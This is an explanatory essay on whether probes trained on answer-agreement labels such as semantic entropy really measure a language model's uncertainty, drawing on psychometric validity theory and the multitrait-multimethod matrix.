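# Construct validity of probes trained on behavioural proxy labels

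## Probes, proxy labels and three measures of confidence

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers at each layer before it produces each word of an answer. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from those numbers while the model stays fixed. Training a probe requires labelled examples, but researchers can't directly label some properties, such as how uncertain a model is. They instead label the examples by something the model does, such as giving the same answer each time they ask a question. This label is a proxy for the property, which is called the construct. The trained probe may detect the construct, the behaviour, or something else that correlates with both. Its construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading its score as a measure of the construct.

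In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) asked a language model what colour the Broncos' uniforms were in Super Bowl 50. It answered "Orange" ten times out of ten, but the uniforms were white. Asked which substance yields oxygen and hydrogen under electrolysis, it answered "Water" ten times out of ten, which is right. A researcher who labels questions by agreement between answers would mark both as "certain". A probe trained on such labels learns to give both a low uncertainty score, so anyone who takes a low score as a sign of safety will trust the wrong answer as much as the right one. When Li and colleagues ran LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, about 12% of its wrong answers were identical in all ten runs.

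That probe may measure the model's uncertainty, which may really be low for the uniforms. It may instead measure only the tendency to repeat an answer. It could also measure a feature of the question, such as the number of plausible answers. A question about a colour has few, which makes repetition more likely. The training labels fit all three readings.

### Hidden states and linear probes

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it has a vector of numbers for each token position, called the hidden state and written h. In Llama-2-7B, which recurs in this literature, h has 4,096 entries.

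Alain and Bengio introduced the linear classifier probe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), as a way to see what each layer of a network makes available. In their networks, a straight boundary separated the classes better the deeper the layer. Most probes of this kind are logistic regressions:

score = w·h + b

Here w holds one weight for each entry of h, the dot multiplies matching entries and adds up the products, and b is a constant. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into a probability between 0 and 1. For example, if h = (2, −1), w = (0.5, 1) and b = 0.3, the score is 1 − 1 + 0.3 = 0.3 and the probability is 0.57. Training adjusts w and b so that examples with a positive label get high probabilities and the rest get low ones, usually with a penalty on large weights. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of hidden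 states, and the score increases the further a state lies along it.

The researcher has to choose which hidden state to read. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained probes at many layers to predict whether a model's sampled answers would differ in meaning. The later layers generally did best for answers of a few words. For sentence-length answers, the best layer was more often in the middle of the network, which they attributed to the last layers mainly predicting the next token. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, trained a probe at every layer and picked the best one on a separate development set, to avoid choosing a layer that happened to do well on the test questions.

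Token position matters more for interpretation. Kossen and colleagues read the hidden state either at the last token of the question or at the end of the model's answer. A state read before the answer depends only on the prompt, so the probe gives the same score whatever the model answers. It can grade questions, but it cannot tell a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question. A state read after the answer also depends on the answer, which allowed Gekhman and colleagues to use a probe to rank rival answers to a single question.

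This distinction is easy to get wrong in code. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) meant to read only the last prompt token, but an early version of their software kept recording while the model wrote its answer. They fixed the error and added a test.

### AUROC

Most studies grade probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing; a tie counts as half. Suppose a probe gives confidence scores to five answers:

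| Answer | Probe score | Correct? | Same answer every time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| B | 0.7 | yes | yes |
| C | 0.6 | no | yes |
| D | 0.4 | yes | no |
| E | 0.2 | no | no |

Three answers are correct and two are wrong, which makes six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher score in every pair except one, where D is correct but scores below C. The AUROC for correctness is therefore 5/6, or 0.83. If the answers are labelled by agreement instead, A, B and C are the positives. The same scores then rank every positive above every negative, so the AUROC is 1. Because AUROC depends on the labels as well as the scores, a probe can predict its training labels perfectly and still do less well on the property of interest.

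### Three ways to measure a model's confidence

Besides probes, researchers use verbalized confidence and repeated sampling to measure a model's confidence. Verbalized confidence is what the model states when asked how sure it is. Ghosh and colleagues elicited it in three formats: a whole number from 0 to 100, a choice among five phrases running from "certain" to "no idea", and a decision to answer or pass under a scoring rule that penalized errors. Repeated sampling puts the same question to the model several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and measures how far the answers agree. Ghosh and colleagues observe that researchers often treat the three measures as interchangeable, but in their data verbalized confidence barely correlated with the other two.

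Anyone who can read a model's output can collect its stated confidence or repeated samples, but a probe needs the model's hidden states, which companies that sell access to their models seldom provide. Kossen and colleagues put the extra computation for sampling at five to ten times that of a single answer, so they built probes that use one pass through the model to predict the result of sampling.

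Readers may also confuse agreement between samples with token probability, the probability the model assigns to the words it produces. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives an example where the two differ. A small Qwen model chose option D on a multiple-choice question with a token entropy of 0.000 bits, which indicates complete certainty. Five samples then produced D, A, B, D and C, and the correct answer was B.

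### What a probe can learn from

The same hidden states can serve to train quite different probes, depending on the label. Four kinds of label recur:

| Label | What the researcher records | Describes | Needs a reference answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | whether one answer matches the reference | an answer | yes |
| Answer agreement | how far repeated samples share a meaning | a question | no |
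| Self-judgement | the model's yes-or-no verdict on its own answer | an answer | no |
| Fraction correct | the share of repeated samples that match the reference | a question | yes |

Correctness labels depend on how answers are marked. Kossen and colleagues scored short answers by word overlap with the reference and had GPT-4 compare the longer ones. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced P(True), a graded form of self-judgement. It is the probability a model assigns to "True" when shown a proposed answer. The fraction-correct label comes from the same paper. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, and defined its true value as the share of sampled answers that are correct.

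Agreement labels are attractive because they need no answer key, so a researcher can compute them for any question. Kossen and colleagues also argue that the spread of a model's answers should be easier to find in its hidden states than correctness, because the spread is a property of the model, while correctness depends on outside facts and its marking can be noisy. They reported that probes trained on agreement predicted errors on unfamiliar datasets better than probes trained on correctness. But their theoretical argument is only a reason to expect that the spread is readable, not that it closely tracks uncertainty or error.

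Kossen and colleagues take the hidden state from a single most-likely answer but compute the label from ten other samples. The label therefore describes the question rather than that answer, even when the probe uses the hidden state from the end of the answer.

### Semantic entropy, step by step

The usual agreement label is semantic entropy. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compute it in three steps.

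**Sample.** They draw ten answers to the question at temperature 1, where the model picks words in proportion to the probabilities it assigns them, after a cut-off removes unlikely words. They also draw one answer at temperature 0.1, treat it as the model's best attempt, and mark it for correctness.

The grouping step puts two answers in the same cluster if each entails the other, given the question. For a question about the capital of France, "Paris" and "It's Paris" entail each other, but "Paris" and "Rome" do not. A second language model judges entailment, comparing each new answer with one member of each existing cluster. If none match, the new answer starts its own cluster. The result depends on how finely the second model distinguishes between answers. When asked about the launch of a television service, one model sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year, and the method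 counted this as disagreement.

**Take the entropy.** If cluster k holds n_k of the N answers, its share is p_k = n_k/N, and the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

with the sum running over all clusters. This is the discrete version, which uses only counts. The fuller version weights answers by the probabilities the model gave them, and Farquhar and colleagues found that the two perform similarly.

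Take ten answers that fall into clusters of seven, two and one. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the terms are

0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 0.80 nats.

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. Some papers use base 2 and report the result in bits, which would make the same value 1.16. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum entropy, ln 10, or 2.30 nats. Ten answers with one meaning give a single share of 1, and since ln 1 = 0, the entropy is 0.

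The entropy formula does not use the correct answer. The ten replies of "Orange" have an entropy of 0, as would ten replies of "White". The 7/2/1 split has an entropy of 0.80 whether the correct answer is in the cluster of seven, two or one, or in none of them, but the fraction-correct label would be 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 or 0 respectively.

Farquhar and colleagues explicitly targeted answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with the random seed. They set aside errors that a model repeats because it learned them from its training data. The measure does well within that scope, with an average AUROC of 0.79 for predicting wrong answers across 30 combinations of model and task. This suggests that many of the errors in those tests varied from sample to sample.

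Other datasets contain many more repeated errors. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in some datasets, the model is wrong on nearly half of the questions for which all its sampled answers share one meaning. Among these questions, semantic entropy has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because every score is 0 and every pair is a tie. TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, is hard for semantic entropy for the same reason. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.58 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes of correctness.

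In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) measured the share of wrong answers whose samples formed a single cluster. It ranged from 39% on a set of ambiguous questions to 99% on summaries of financial texts. The 99% figure probably overstates the problem. They grouped answers by applying a cut-off to a similarity score. On the financial summaries, a graded measure built from the same similarities reached an AUROC of 0.75 for GPT-5.4, compared with 0.49 for standard semantic entropy, so the grouping evidently removed some real variation. Even so, standard semantic entropy did no better than 0.62 for GPT-5.4 on any of their seven benchmarks.

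### From entropy to a yes-or-no label

Logistic regression needs two classes, so researchers split the entropies at a threshold. Kossen and colleagues choose the threshold that minimises the total squared distance between the entropies and their group's average. Ghosh and colleagues use the median entropy for each combination of model and dataset.

The choice of cut can change a question's label. Suppose six questions are sampled ten times each. Three have identical answers (entropy 0), one splits 9/1 (0.33), one splits 7/2/1 (0.80), and one splits into five pairs (1.61). The median lies between 0 and 0.33, so a median cut labels the 9/1 question "inconsistent". The least-squares cut falls between 0.33 and 0.80, where the total squared distance is 0.41, against 0.49 for the next best place, so it labels the same question "low entropy". With either cut, a question's label depends on the other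 questions in the set.

The uniforms and water questions both have an entropy of 0, so they get the same label under any threshold, and training penalises the probe for giving either a high uncertainty score. If the hidden states contain a sign that the orange answer is wrong, training on these labels does not directly teach the probe to use it. The probe might still learn to use that sign if it also appears on questions where the answers vary.

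### Four properties to keep apart

An answer's correctness depends on the world, while variation in a model's answers depends on the model and the sampling procedure, and can change with the temperature. Chauhan (2026), in *DECK*, sorts errors by whether they vary and by whether the model gives their words high probability, and calls the stable, high-probability ones "entrenched". Low variation doesn't always mean confidence, since ten replies of "I don't know" would form one cluster with an entropy of 0. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue for separating such admitted uncertainty from confident error. They surveyed 24 people who had written hallucination papers, of whom 23 agreed that the two should be kept distinct and four said that their own work had done so.

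The terminology is also confusing, because Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for a wrong answer that changes from sample to sample, while Kim and colleagues use it for one that stays wrong under every rephrasing they try.

A model **endorses** an answer if it replies that the answer is right when asked. Gekhman and colleagues give an example in which endorsement, production and correctness do not match. They asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose number is also the name of a BMW engine. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. When it judged the candidates one at a time, it assigned a P(True) of 0.98 both to "Volvo Buses", which is right, and to "BMW Group", which is wrong. A probe trained on correctness in the same model ranked both correct candidates above all the wrong ones.

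The remaining property is how **hard** the question is for any model. The other three tend to change together with difficulty, so a probe that detected only difficulty could appear to detect error or uncertainty. For example, in Chauhan's results for Llama-3-8B, 87% of cases fell in the region of consistent, high-probability answers when the questions were about subjects with popular Wikipedia pages, compared with 13% when the subjects were rarely viewed. The gap is wide, although the popular group had only 45 questions.

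Kadavath and colleagues raised this worry about their own P(IK): a model might be learning how hard a question is in general, not whether it knows the answer itself. As a partial check, they took two models of similar ability with different training data and had each predict its own successes and the other's. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own, which suggests that the predictions use some information specific to the model, in addition to any effect of general difficulty.

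## Construct validity and the multitrait-multimethod test

Like Kadavath and colleagues, psychologists have worried that a score may partly reflect something other than what it is meant to measure. An anxiety test can't be checked against a person's true level of anxiety, because nobody can look that up. In the 1950s, psychologists worked out what other evidence could support such a test, and most of their reasoning also applies to probes.

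### Three accounts of validity

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, argued that a construct gets its meaning from the laws in which it occurs. They called the set of these laws a nomological network. Some laws connect the construct to other constructs, and some to things researchers can observe. To validate a test, a researcher derives predictions from the network and checks them.

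"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes a made-up test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.) Someone who only wants to predict sweating needs no further evidence. But if the tester says that the test measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can answer that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students might sweat too. Further studies in the example show that the scores correlate 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale and 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. Academic ambition should correlate with vocational aims, so these negligible correlations count against the critic's interpretation.

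An uncertainty probe would need a network of the same kind. Its score should fall when a researcher adds to the prompt a passage containing the answer, and stay about the same when the researcher rewords the question without changing its meaning. The score should usually be higher for wrong answers, though not always, because a model can be confidently wrong. If a question is hard for most models but easy for this one, the score should be low. A probe that passed only the check on wrong answers could just as well be detecting difficult questions.

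A very close match with its criterion can also count against a test. Cronbach and Meehl point out that designers of intelligence tests first pick items on which older children do better, but that an item correlating 0.95 with age among primary-school children would be suspect. A probe for uncertainty that reproduced its agreement labels almost perfectly would be suspect for a similar reason. When a model consistently replies "I don't know", its answers agree with each other, but a measure of uncertainty should depart from the agreement label.

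Failed predictions are harder to interpret. If the score stayed high after the researcher added the helpful passage, the probe might be at fault, or the model might not have used the passage. Researchers also have to agree on the network before they can agree on how to interpret a result. If one takes "uncertainty" to mean the spread of answers a model might give and another takes it to mean the chance that the answer is wrong, the same result can support the probe under the first definition and count against it under the second.

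Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, treats validity as a property of the interpretation of a score, not of the test itself, and describes two main ways an interpretation can fail. The test may leave out part of the construct, which he calls construct underrepresentation. Its scores may also vary for reasons unrelated to the construct, which he calls construct-irrelevant variance. A history test written in difficult prose has the second fault, because poor readers who know their history will score low. An agreement-trained probe could have both faults. It may miss doubt about an answer that the model always repeats, and its score may rise with the number of plausible answers to a question. Either fault can come from the training labels as well as from the probe.

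What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct. Messick notes that skill in communicating mathematical ideas could be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs to the broader construct that American mathematics teachers call "mathematical power". Similarly, question difficulty contaminates a measure of a model's own uncertainty but belongs in a measure of the chance of error.

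Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed a simpler and stricter definition. A test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlations alone can't establish this. If difficult questions both make a model uncertain and raise a probe's score by some separate route, uncertainty and the score will correlate although neither affects the other. A researcher would have to show how uncertainty changes the hidden state that the probe reads. Pushing the hidden state along the probe's direction and watching the answers change tests whether the direction affects behaviour, not whether uncertainty affects the score. The attribute must also exist, and a model may have no single state of uncertainty, only separate processes for, say, unfamiliar names and ambiguous questions.

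Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares the network, causal and "inferential" accounts and prefers the network account. Freiesleben argues that the causal account requires too many assumptions about what exists, and that the inferential account gives too little substance to the meaning of a construct. The paper is about benchmarks for capabilities such as reasoning. For probes, the causal account looks somewhat more practical because researchers can alter a model's hidden states directly, but they still have to assume that a state of uncertainty exists in the model.

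Network-building is also difficult in practice. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few psychologists have followed the 1955 advice to quantify construct validity, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. AI benchmarks have a similar problem. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found recurring choices of task and scoring that undermine the conclusions drawn from them.

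### Campbell and Fiske's four criteria

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned part of this programme into a table that anyone can check. They start from the observation that every score depends on both the trait and the method of measuring it. A teacher's ratings of pupils, for instance, depend partly on the pupils and partly on the teacher's general liking for each of them. With one trait and one method, a researcher can't separate the two influences. They therefore recommend measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and correlating every measure with every other. They look for four things in the resulting matrix:

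1. Two methods of measuring the same construct should correlate clearly above zero, and strongly enough to be worth pursuing.
2. That correlation should be higher than the correlations between measures that share neither construct nor method.
3. It should also be higher than the correlations between different constructs measured by the same method.
4. The constructs should be related to each other in the same pattern whichever methods the researcher uses.

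Meeting the first criterion is evidence of convergent validity. The other three concern discriminant validity, the separation between measures of things that are meant to differ.

Campbell and Fiske found that published tests often failed even the requirement that two measures of the same trait correlate more highly than measures that share neither trait nor method. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated each other's courtesy, honesty, poise and drive, and also took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. The ratings of different traits correlated between 0.63 and 0.78, while the two methods of measuring the same trait correlated between 0.10 and 0.16. The ratings probably reflected mostly how much the children liked each other, though someone who had seen only the ratings might have concluded that courteous children are nearly always honest.

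A test can also fail by correlating too well with a measure of something else. Campbell and Fiske rearranged data from a 1936 study of a test of "social intelligence", which included remembering names and faces and recognising mental states. The parts of the test correlated with each other between 0.23 and 0.31, generally less than they correlated with parts of a test of mental alertness. The data were therefore no evidence that social intelligence was a separate ability. A probe for uncertainty could fail in the same way if its scores correlated too well with question difficulty.

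### An invented matrix for a probe

Suppose researchers want to know whether a probe detects a model's own uncertainty or the difficulty of the question for models in general. They take 500 questions and measure both constructs in two ways. For uncertainty by sampling, they compute the semantic entropy of the model's own answers. For difficulty by sampling, they draw answers from a group of other models and record the share that are wrong. They then train two probes on the same hidden state of the original model, one to predict uncertainty and the other to predict difficulty. The correlations in this table are invented:

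| | Uncertainty, probe | Difficulty, probe | Uncertainty, sampling | Difficulty, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty, probe | – | | | |
| Difficulty, probe | 0.75 | – | | |
| Uncertainty, sampling | 0.60 | 0.40 | – | |
| Difficulty, sampling | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.50 | – |

The two methods correlate at 0.60 for uncertainty and 0.55 for difficulty. With 500 questions, chance would rarely produce a correlation above about 0.09, so the measures converge. Both values also exceed the correlations between measures that differ in both construct and method, which are 0.45 and 0.40.

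Sampling passes the within-method comparison because the same-trait correlations between methods, 0.60 and 0.55, are both higher than the 0.50 correlation between its two measures. The probes fail because they correlate 0.75 with each other, which means the uncertainty probe correlates more strongly with a probe for a different trait than with another measure of uncertainty.

The researchers can't test the fourth criterion, because two constructs have only one relation between them and so there is no pattern to compare across methods. To test it, they would need at least one more construct, such as how familiar the topic is.

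The 0.75 correlation shows a method effect. Uncertainty and difficulty correlate at 0.40 or 0.45 when they are measured by different methods and only 0.50 when both are measured by sampling, but 0.75 when both are measured by probes. This is probably because both probes take the same hidden state as input and can pick up the same features of a question, such as its topic or length. Researchers who had only the two probes might conclude that this model's uncertainty is almost the same as general difficulty, when much of the overlap comes from how they measured it.

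This reading assumes that the measures are about equally reliable, meaning that each would give similar results if repeated. Campbell and Fiske warn that an unreliable measure on one side can exaggerate the method effect on the other. This is a concern here because a probe always gives the same score for the same hidden state, while the entropy of ten random answers changes from one batch to the next.

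Suppose that two batches of samples correlate 0.70 and that the probes are perfectly repeatable. The standard correction divides each correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. The correlation between the uncertainty measures rises to 0.60/√0.70 = 0.72, and the correlation between the difficulty measures rises to 0.55/√0.70 = 0.66. The correlation between the two sampling measures becomes 0.50/0.70 = 0.71, and the correlations between measures that share neither trait nor method become 0.54 and 0.48. The correlation between the probes stays at 0.75, which is still the highest value, so the probes still fail, though by much less. Sampling now passes narrowly for uncertainty and fails for difficulty. It did well in the raw table partly because noise had lowered the correlation between its two measures.

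### Probes that learn from sampling

The example left out where the probes' training labels came from. If the researchers trained the uncertainty probe on semantic entropy, the probe isn't a separate method from sampling.

Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on one scale, with agreement between very similar ways of measuring a trait at the reliability end and agreement between very different ways at the validity end. A probe trained on agreement among sampled answers and the sampling that supplied its labels belong near the reliability end. If the two correlate on new questions, the probe has learned to reproduce the sampling results, which saves computation. But the correlation is weak evidence that either measures uncertainty, because anything else that affects the sampling results can also affect the probe.

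One of the human studies in the 1959 paper had a milder form of this problem. Trainee clinical psychologists rated themselves and their teammates on 22 traits, and staff members rated the trainees after seeing those ratings. For assertiveness, staff and teammates' ratings correlated 0.71, compared with 0.46 for teammates' ratings and self-ratings. Campbell and Fiske mention that the staff may have agreed more closely with the teammates because they had seen the teammates' ratings. There were other possible reasons, including that both groups saw the trainees from outside. Campbell and Fiske gave the most weight to the comparison between self-ratings and teammates' ratings, which the raters had made separately.

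When two methods overlap, the overlap tends to raise all the correlations between them, so the matrix is usually still informative if the same-construct correlations stand out above the rest. This comparison doesn't work well for probes trained on sampling. If the uncertainty probe learns from sampled uncertainty and the difficulty probe from sampled difficulty, training specifically raises the correlation between each probe and the sampled measure it learned from (0.60 and 0.55 in the example). The probes would then pass the first two criteria largely because of their training.

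Comparing the probe with a measure that didn't supply its labels gives more independence. For a probe trained on agreement, a researcher could use verbalized confidence, for example, or a measure of uncertainty from a different question format. Full independence is probably impossible because every method gets its data from the same model, but Campbell and Fiske accept that independence comes in degrees and ask for as much variety as the construct allows.

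A probe can still be better than its labels. Cronbach and Meehl describe a "bootstraps" effect, in which people come to trust a measure more than the crude standard it was built on. People first judged temperature by touch, and accepted the mercury thermometer because it roughly agreed with touch. Thermometer readings then proved more consistent between observers and followed more regular laws, such as stable melting points. Early intelligence tests gained acceptance partly because they agreed with teachers' judgements, but psychologists later trusted the test when a teacher disagreed with it.

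An agreement-trained probe could improve on sampling in the same way, perhaps by averaging out the noise in individual labels. To show this, researchers would need evidence that the probe beats sampling on some measure other than agreement with sampling. The most telling evidence would come from errors that the model repeats every time, because the label itself is misleading in those cases.

### Why three measures of uncertainty are not enough

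Comparing probes, verbalized confidence and repeated sampling can show whether the three measures correlate, but a comparison with only one construct can't show that they measure a model's uncertainty. If all three tracked question difficulty instead, they would still correlate strongly and pass the test of convergence. Campbell and Fiske call this kind of comparison a fragment of a matrix. They say such fragments were common in psychology and tended to hide how much of a score came from the method.

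Researchers who use language models as measuring instruments also tend to test only convergent validity. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) examines 50 tasks in which social scientists prompted a model to measure a concept, such as whether a post is offensive. In more than three-quarters of the tasks, they compared the model's output with another measure of the same concept. They rarely checked any other aspect of validity, and for eight tasks they reported no validation.

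Low correlations, such as those Ghosh and colleagues found for verbalized confidence, are ambiguous too. Campbell and Fiske would consider whether neither method measures the construct, only one does, or the construct isn't a single thing. "Confidence" could loosely refer to a habit of speech, a spread of possible answers and a state inside the model. Studies of social bias face the same ambiguity. Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences*, note that tests aimed at similar biases in language models often fail to correlate, and suggest using the conflicting results to find out when a bias appears.

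A full matrix would use the three methods to measure other constructs as well. With uncertainty, general difficulty and topic familiarity, it would have nine measures and 36 correlations. Nine of these would compare the same construct across methods, nine would compare different constructs within a method, and the other 18 would compare different constructs across methods. Some measures would be easy to collect. For example, a researcher could measure verbalized difficulty by asking the model what share of other models would answer correctly.

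The choice of constructs matters more than their number. Campbell and Fiske say that social poise would probably be easy to separate from an interest in art, but that someone proposing a test of poise should also separate it from leadership. Similarly, showing that an uncertainty probe doesn't simply track question length is a start, but question difficulty is a more serious alternative explanation. Even a good result would apply only to the constructs in the matrix, because no study can separate a trait from every other trait.

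Difficulty is also awkward to separate from uncertainty, because hard questions presumably make models more uncertain, so the two should correlate even if every measure is perfect. For this reason, Campbell and Fiske advise including at least two constructs that theory predicts to be unrelated. Any correlation between those must come from the methods or from a mistake in the theory.

### Precedents from personality tests for models

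*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) applied this kind of test to 18 language models. Each model answered two standard questionnaires, of 300 and 44 items, that cover the same five traits, including extraversion and agreeableness. Because a model would tend to give similar answers each time, the researchers varied the prompts, asking it to answer as people with different short biographies. They then correlated the two questionnaires across 1,250 prompt variations. For each model, they required the correlations between matching traits to exceed those between different traits by at least 0.40 on average. Some models met their standards of reliability and validity under particular prompts, and the evidence was stronger for larger models and for those trained to follow instructions.

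That is a clear numerical test of discrimination, and a similar rule could work for probes. Its weakness is that the two methods are so alike, since both ask a model to rate short statements about itself on a five-point scale. Human data suggest how much this similarity can matter. In one matrix that Campbell and Fiske reprint, scores on a personality questionnaire correlated about 0.52 on average with people's direct self-ratings on the same traits, but only 0.33 with ratings by their peers.

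Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, used methods that differed more from each other. Contreras asked 25 models to describe their own behaviour on five traits, such as verbosity and guardedness, and compared the answers with the models' responses to ordinary requests. People rated a sample of the responses, and three other language models rated all of them. The two sets of ratings correlated 0.51 on average across the five traits. The models' descriptions of themselves correlated only 0.09 with the human ratings, even though the questionnaire had high internal consistency. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but with 25 models even that estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero.

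When Contreras replaced direct statements with short scenarios aimed at the same tendencies, the convergence disappeared, and the models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated. Researchers could miss a similar failure in a probe if they tested it only on the question format it was trained on.

The study also found agreement that could mislead. For responsiveness, a trait close to general helpfulness, self-descriptions correlated 0.53 with other models' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. A researcher who had used only model judges would have thought the questionnaire worked fairly well for this trait. The difference is barely statistically significant, so it may not replicate. But the models and their judges could share an idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like. Two confidence measures taken from one model have even more in common, so their agreement could mislead in the same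 way.

### When prediction is enough

Construct validity may not matter to someone who runs a question-answering service. If a probe's score predicts which answers are wrong, they can send those answers to a person for checking, whatever the probe measures. Psychologists have long accepted this argument for some uses of tests. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an employer who doesn't care whether workers can manipulate blocks, but uses a block test because it predicts something the employer does care about. Messick agrees that reading skill isn't a contaminant in a test used only to predict performance in a job that requires reading.

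The argument is sound for a claim about prediction under stable conditions. Suppose the service keeps the same model, receives the same mix of questions and regularly checks a random sample of answers. If high scores continue to predict errors in those samples, the operator has the evidence needed to support the claim. A probe that had only learned to detect difficult questions would be acceptable, because many of the errors occur on those questions.

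The operator would need to test the probe against errors rather than agreement labels, and would also want to know which errors it misses. A probe can score well on average and still miss nearly all the mistakes that a model makes consistently.

A probe's past predictive accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy once conditions change. Cronbach and Meehl observe that counsellors often have to forecast behaviour in situations where nobody has tried the test, and must then rely on what they know about the construct. Suppose a service's operator gives the model a search tool. The model now answers questions about obscure people correctly, because it can look them up, but makes more mistakes on common topics where the search returns outdated pages. A probe that had learned to detect obscurity would flag wrong answers before the change but many correct ones after it. A probe that detected the model's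 uncertainty might remain more accurate. Unless the operator knows which of these the probe detects, they can't tell in advance how well it will work after the change.

Where correct answers are easy to obtain, the operator's best policy is probably to retest the probe after every change, which also avoids the debate about constructs. But retesting against errors again requires an answer key, which agreement labels were meant to make unnecessary. It also cannot prevent harm done between the change and the new test.

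Predictive success isn't enough to show what a model represents, even under stable conditions. A paper may say that a model "knows when it is uncertain", or that its hidden states encode uncertainty separately from difficulty. Both statements could be false even if a probe predicts errors accurately, because a probe that detects difficulty could predict them just as well.

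## Criterion contamination in training and test labels

Retesting a probe against errors works only if someone marks the errors accurately. Personnel psychologists have long had the same problem with hiring tests. They check a test against a record of later job performance, such as a supervisor's ratings, and call this record the criterion. A faulty criterion can make a test look better or worse than it is.

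### The label as a criterion

*The theory and classification of criterion bias* (Brogden and Taylor, 1950) sorts the faults of criteria into types. The two that matter most for probes correspond to the faults that Messick describes in tests. Criterion contamination occurs when something other than the performance a criterion should record affects it, and criterion deficiency occurs when the criterion misses part of that performance. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) illustrates both with the training grades that the American armed forces used to validate their aptitude test. The grades came largely from written tests, so they could depend on verbal ability more than the jobs did and leave out tasks such as handling equipment.

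*Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching guide from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), gives the classic case of contamination. A supervisor learns that a worker got a top score on a reasoning test, and then rates the worker's decisions. The rating may reflect the test score as much as the decisions. The test will then appear to predict good decisions even if it doesn't.

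The National Research Council points out that contamination is most harmful when the irrelevant factor also affects the test. If a supervisor prefers tall workers, the ratings become less accurate, but this doesn't make a reasoning test look more valid unless tall workers also score higher on it.

The criterion for a probe is the label. Researchers usually train the probe on some of the labels and test it on the rest, so a fault in the labelling procedure affects both what the probe learns and how well it seems to have learned it.

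### What contaminates an agreement label

An agreement label is meant to measure a model's uncertainty, but it also depends on how researchers sample and group the answers. For example, although a study normally uses one temperature throughout, the choice of temperature can change which questions have higher entropy than others. Suppose a model gives two one-word answers to question A with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. For question B, it gives one answer a probability of 0.85 and 15 others 0.01 each. At temperature 1, B has the higher entropy (0.83 nats against 0.67). Temperature 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which nearly eliminates B's unlikely answers, so A has the higher entropy (0.62 nats against 0.02).

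Neither ordering is clearly right. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced semantic entropy and reported that higher temperatures gave more varied but less accurate answers to trivia questions. The measure predicted errors best at a temperature of 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues later sampled at a temperature of 1.

The number of samples matters because ten answers can't reveal every answer that a model might give. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) considered a case in which the second most common meaning is half as frequent as the most common, the third a third as frequent, and so on. They would expect ten samples to miss at least one meaning if there were more than four. The entropy calculated from ten samples also can't exceed 2.30 nats, though 50 equally likely answers have a true entropy of 3.91 nats. Ten samples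 therefore underestimate entropy more for some questions than for others.

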